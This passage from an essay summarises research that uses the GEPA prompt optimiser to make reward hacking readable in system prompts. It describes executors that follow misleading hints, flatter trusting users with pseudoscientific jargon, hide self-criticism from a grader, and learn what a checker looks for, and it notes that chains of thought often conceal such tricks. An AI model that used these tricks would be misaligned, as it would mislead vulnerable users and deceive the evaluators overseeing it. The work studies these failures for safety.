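More recently, in *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026), Biddulph and Carroll tried to make models write down in ordinary English how they earn a reward. They were concerned with reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing what its developers want. Reinforcement learning stores such tricks in the model's weights, where nobody can read them. Biddulph and Carroll instead changed only the system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before a user's message.

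They used an existing method called GEPA, which works with two language models. An executor does the task, and an optimiser rewrites the executor's instructions:

1. Give the executor a starting system prompt.
2. Run it on many training examples and calculate the reward for each response.
3. Show the optimiser the examples, responses and rewards, and have it propose a better prompt.
4. Repeat, keeping the prompts that earn the most reward.

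If the executor needs a trick to earn more reward, the optimiser has to get the trick across through the prompt. The researchers tested this in three settings, each with a flaw they had put there deliberately:

- **Hinted MMLU.** Half of the multiple-choice questions come with a hint that points to a wrong answer. The reward favours following the hint where there is one and answering correctly where there isn't.
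- **Targeted Sycophancy.** Simulated users ask about false or speculative ideas. Notes on past conversations show that some users follow AI advice uncritically while others check it. The reward favours agreeing with the trusting users.
- **Word Chain.** The model links words through common phrases, such as "rock and roll" and then "roll the dice", and criticises its own chain. A model that grades the work reads these criticisms, so admitting a weak link can lower the reward.

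Biddulph and Carroll chose three settings in which a model can cheat without reasoning about it in writing. They compared executors using GEPA's prompts with models trained by reinforcement learning that cheated about as often. They checked whether GEPA's system prompts described the trick and whether the trained models' chains of thought mentioned it. In all three settings, a clear majority of the prompts that caused frequent cheating described the trick, and the chains of thought mentioned it less consistently.

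The difference was clear in Targeted Sycophancy. One optimised prompt told the executor to search its notes for how the user handled advice, then debunk the user's suspicion if they consulted doctors or lawyers, or confirm it with supporting jargon if they acted on advice without checking it. The models trained by reinforcement learning only sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they did not believe what they were telling the user, and very rarely mentioned that they were treating trusting users differently.

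The prompt contains a policy that applies to every response, whereas a chain of thought explains only one. A reader can therefore use the prompt to predict how the executor will treat a new user, much as people can use z* to predict the label of a new photograph. The prompts also revealed details of the reward. They often included an instruction to send sceptical users to a mental health professional, which matched a line in the reward function about suggesting that the user talk to a human.

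### Removing the bad instructions

Developers can also edit a prompt. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete the instructions that described cheating. The executor then generally cheated less and earned less of the flawed reward, but it did better by the standard the researchers cared about, because some of the remaining instructions were useful. A person could do the editing instead, since each run produces only one prompt. The researchers also developed a way to remove instructions that did not contribute to the reward, which made the prompts shorter and easier to check.

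Developers cannot do this with Ngo's oracle. If they deleted "many white pixels" from its explanation, it would go on counting white pixels.

But sometimes the model deleted the main description of the trick and missed text that encouraged it indirectly. In Hinted MMLU, some hints looked like a computer script that would grade the answer. The harmless-looking instruction "You are a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" made the executor copy the script's answer more often. In Targeted Sycophancy, telling the executor to use words such as "quantum" and "surveillance" tended to make it support users' delusions with pseudoscience. The executors still cheated less than they had with the unedited prompts, and the researchers think a careful person could probably spot such leftovers.

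These leftovers matter for Ngo's question because they show that a prompt can cause a behaviour without describing it. Nothing pushed GEPA towards such prompts, since it was not penalised for describing the trick. If developers subtracted reward whenever a prompt looked suspicious, the search might drop the description and keep the jargon. Biddulph and Carroll did not test this. They note that other prompt optimisation methods can find random-looking text that makes a model behave in a certain way, but they do not expect a language model to produce such text if it hasn't been trained to write illegible prompts.

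### What the prompts could not hold

In two of the three settings, no prompt that GEPA found earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Biddulph and Carroll suggest that some strategies may be hard to put into words, as Barnes feared. GEPA's search method may also contribute to the gap, because it makes a few large changes to a text, while reinforcement learning makes many small changes to the weights.

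They narrowed the gap by showing the optimiser responses from a teacher model that had already learned the same task through reinforcement learning. This helped even when they hid the teacher's chain of thought. So at least some of what the teacher had learned could be expressed in English, and the optimiser could work it out from the teacher's behaviour. This is close to the aim of Microscope AI, although the optimiser studied the teacher's behaviour rather than its internals.

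Other researchers have used GEPA on harder work. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) applied it to an agent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of computing tasks. The system prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first phase of training and to 195 in the second. The prompt gained a general checklist, but also a list of lessons tied to particular tasks, with exact file paths, error messages and step-by-step fixes. One lesson listed the phrases that the checking program looked for in the output of a statistics package.

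This is roughly what Ngo predicted would happen to z if only the human prior kept particular facts out of it. Every line is readable, and the lessons may well help on the tasks they came from, but a lesson about one web server's file path is little help on a new problem. A person rating the prompt's plausibility might object to a rule that depends on what the checker looks for. GEPA selects prompts by their results, so it doesn't penalise a prompt for containing such a rule.

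Readable text at least makes this kind of overfitting visible. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) used GEPA on groups of agents and withheld a label that marked something as unsafe from both the agents and GEPA's feedback. The optimised prompts picked up other predictive signals, which anyone can identify by reading the prompts. The paper also tested the same prompts after balancing or reversing the relation between an item's rank and its label. This resembles moving the huskies from snow to grass, except that a reader can see beforehand whether the prompt relies on rank.

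### A model in place of the reader

These experiments differ from imitative generalisation mainly in who reads the text. In Christiano's method, people read z and make the predictions, so z cannot improve the score unless people understand it well enough to use it. In GEPA, the executor reads the prompt, so the text only has to work on a language model. The word "quantum" could therefore affect the executor's willingness to support a delusion, while a person who read the same instruction would probably just use the word.

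The human prior is also missing or very weak. The optimiser tends to write ordinary English, which keeps the prompts readable, but nobody scores them for plausibility during the search. Biddulph and Carroll apply human standards only afterwards, when they remove the bad instructions. This works if the prompt describes its tricks openly and somebody recognises them as tricks. It would not help with something like the white-pixel rule in a field where nobody knew which rules were absurd. In imitative generalisation, plausibility affects which z the search finds, so there is some pressure towards a z that merely looks plausible. The method relies on people using z, and on fresh human judgements during the search, to limit that pressure.

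Finally, a prompt can leave out anything the executor already does. In an early version of Word Chain, the prompt told the executor to comment on each phrase "with a ruthlessly critical eye", but the executor often wrote no criticism. It was already avoiding admissions that would have lowered its reward, so an optimised prompt didn't have to tell it to. The researchers fixed this by telling the executor to list as many reasons as possible why each phrase might be invalid. They conclude that developers who want to know what a reward encourages may have to start with a model that does not already cheat.

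People have unstated habits too. Someone who reads that a husky looks like a wolf will look at the dog rather than the ground without being told to. Imitative generalisation depends on such habits because they are part of how people get from D to D*. People share many of these habits and can anticipate their effects in one another, but they have much less idea what a language model will add to the instructions it reads.
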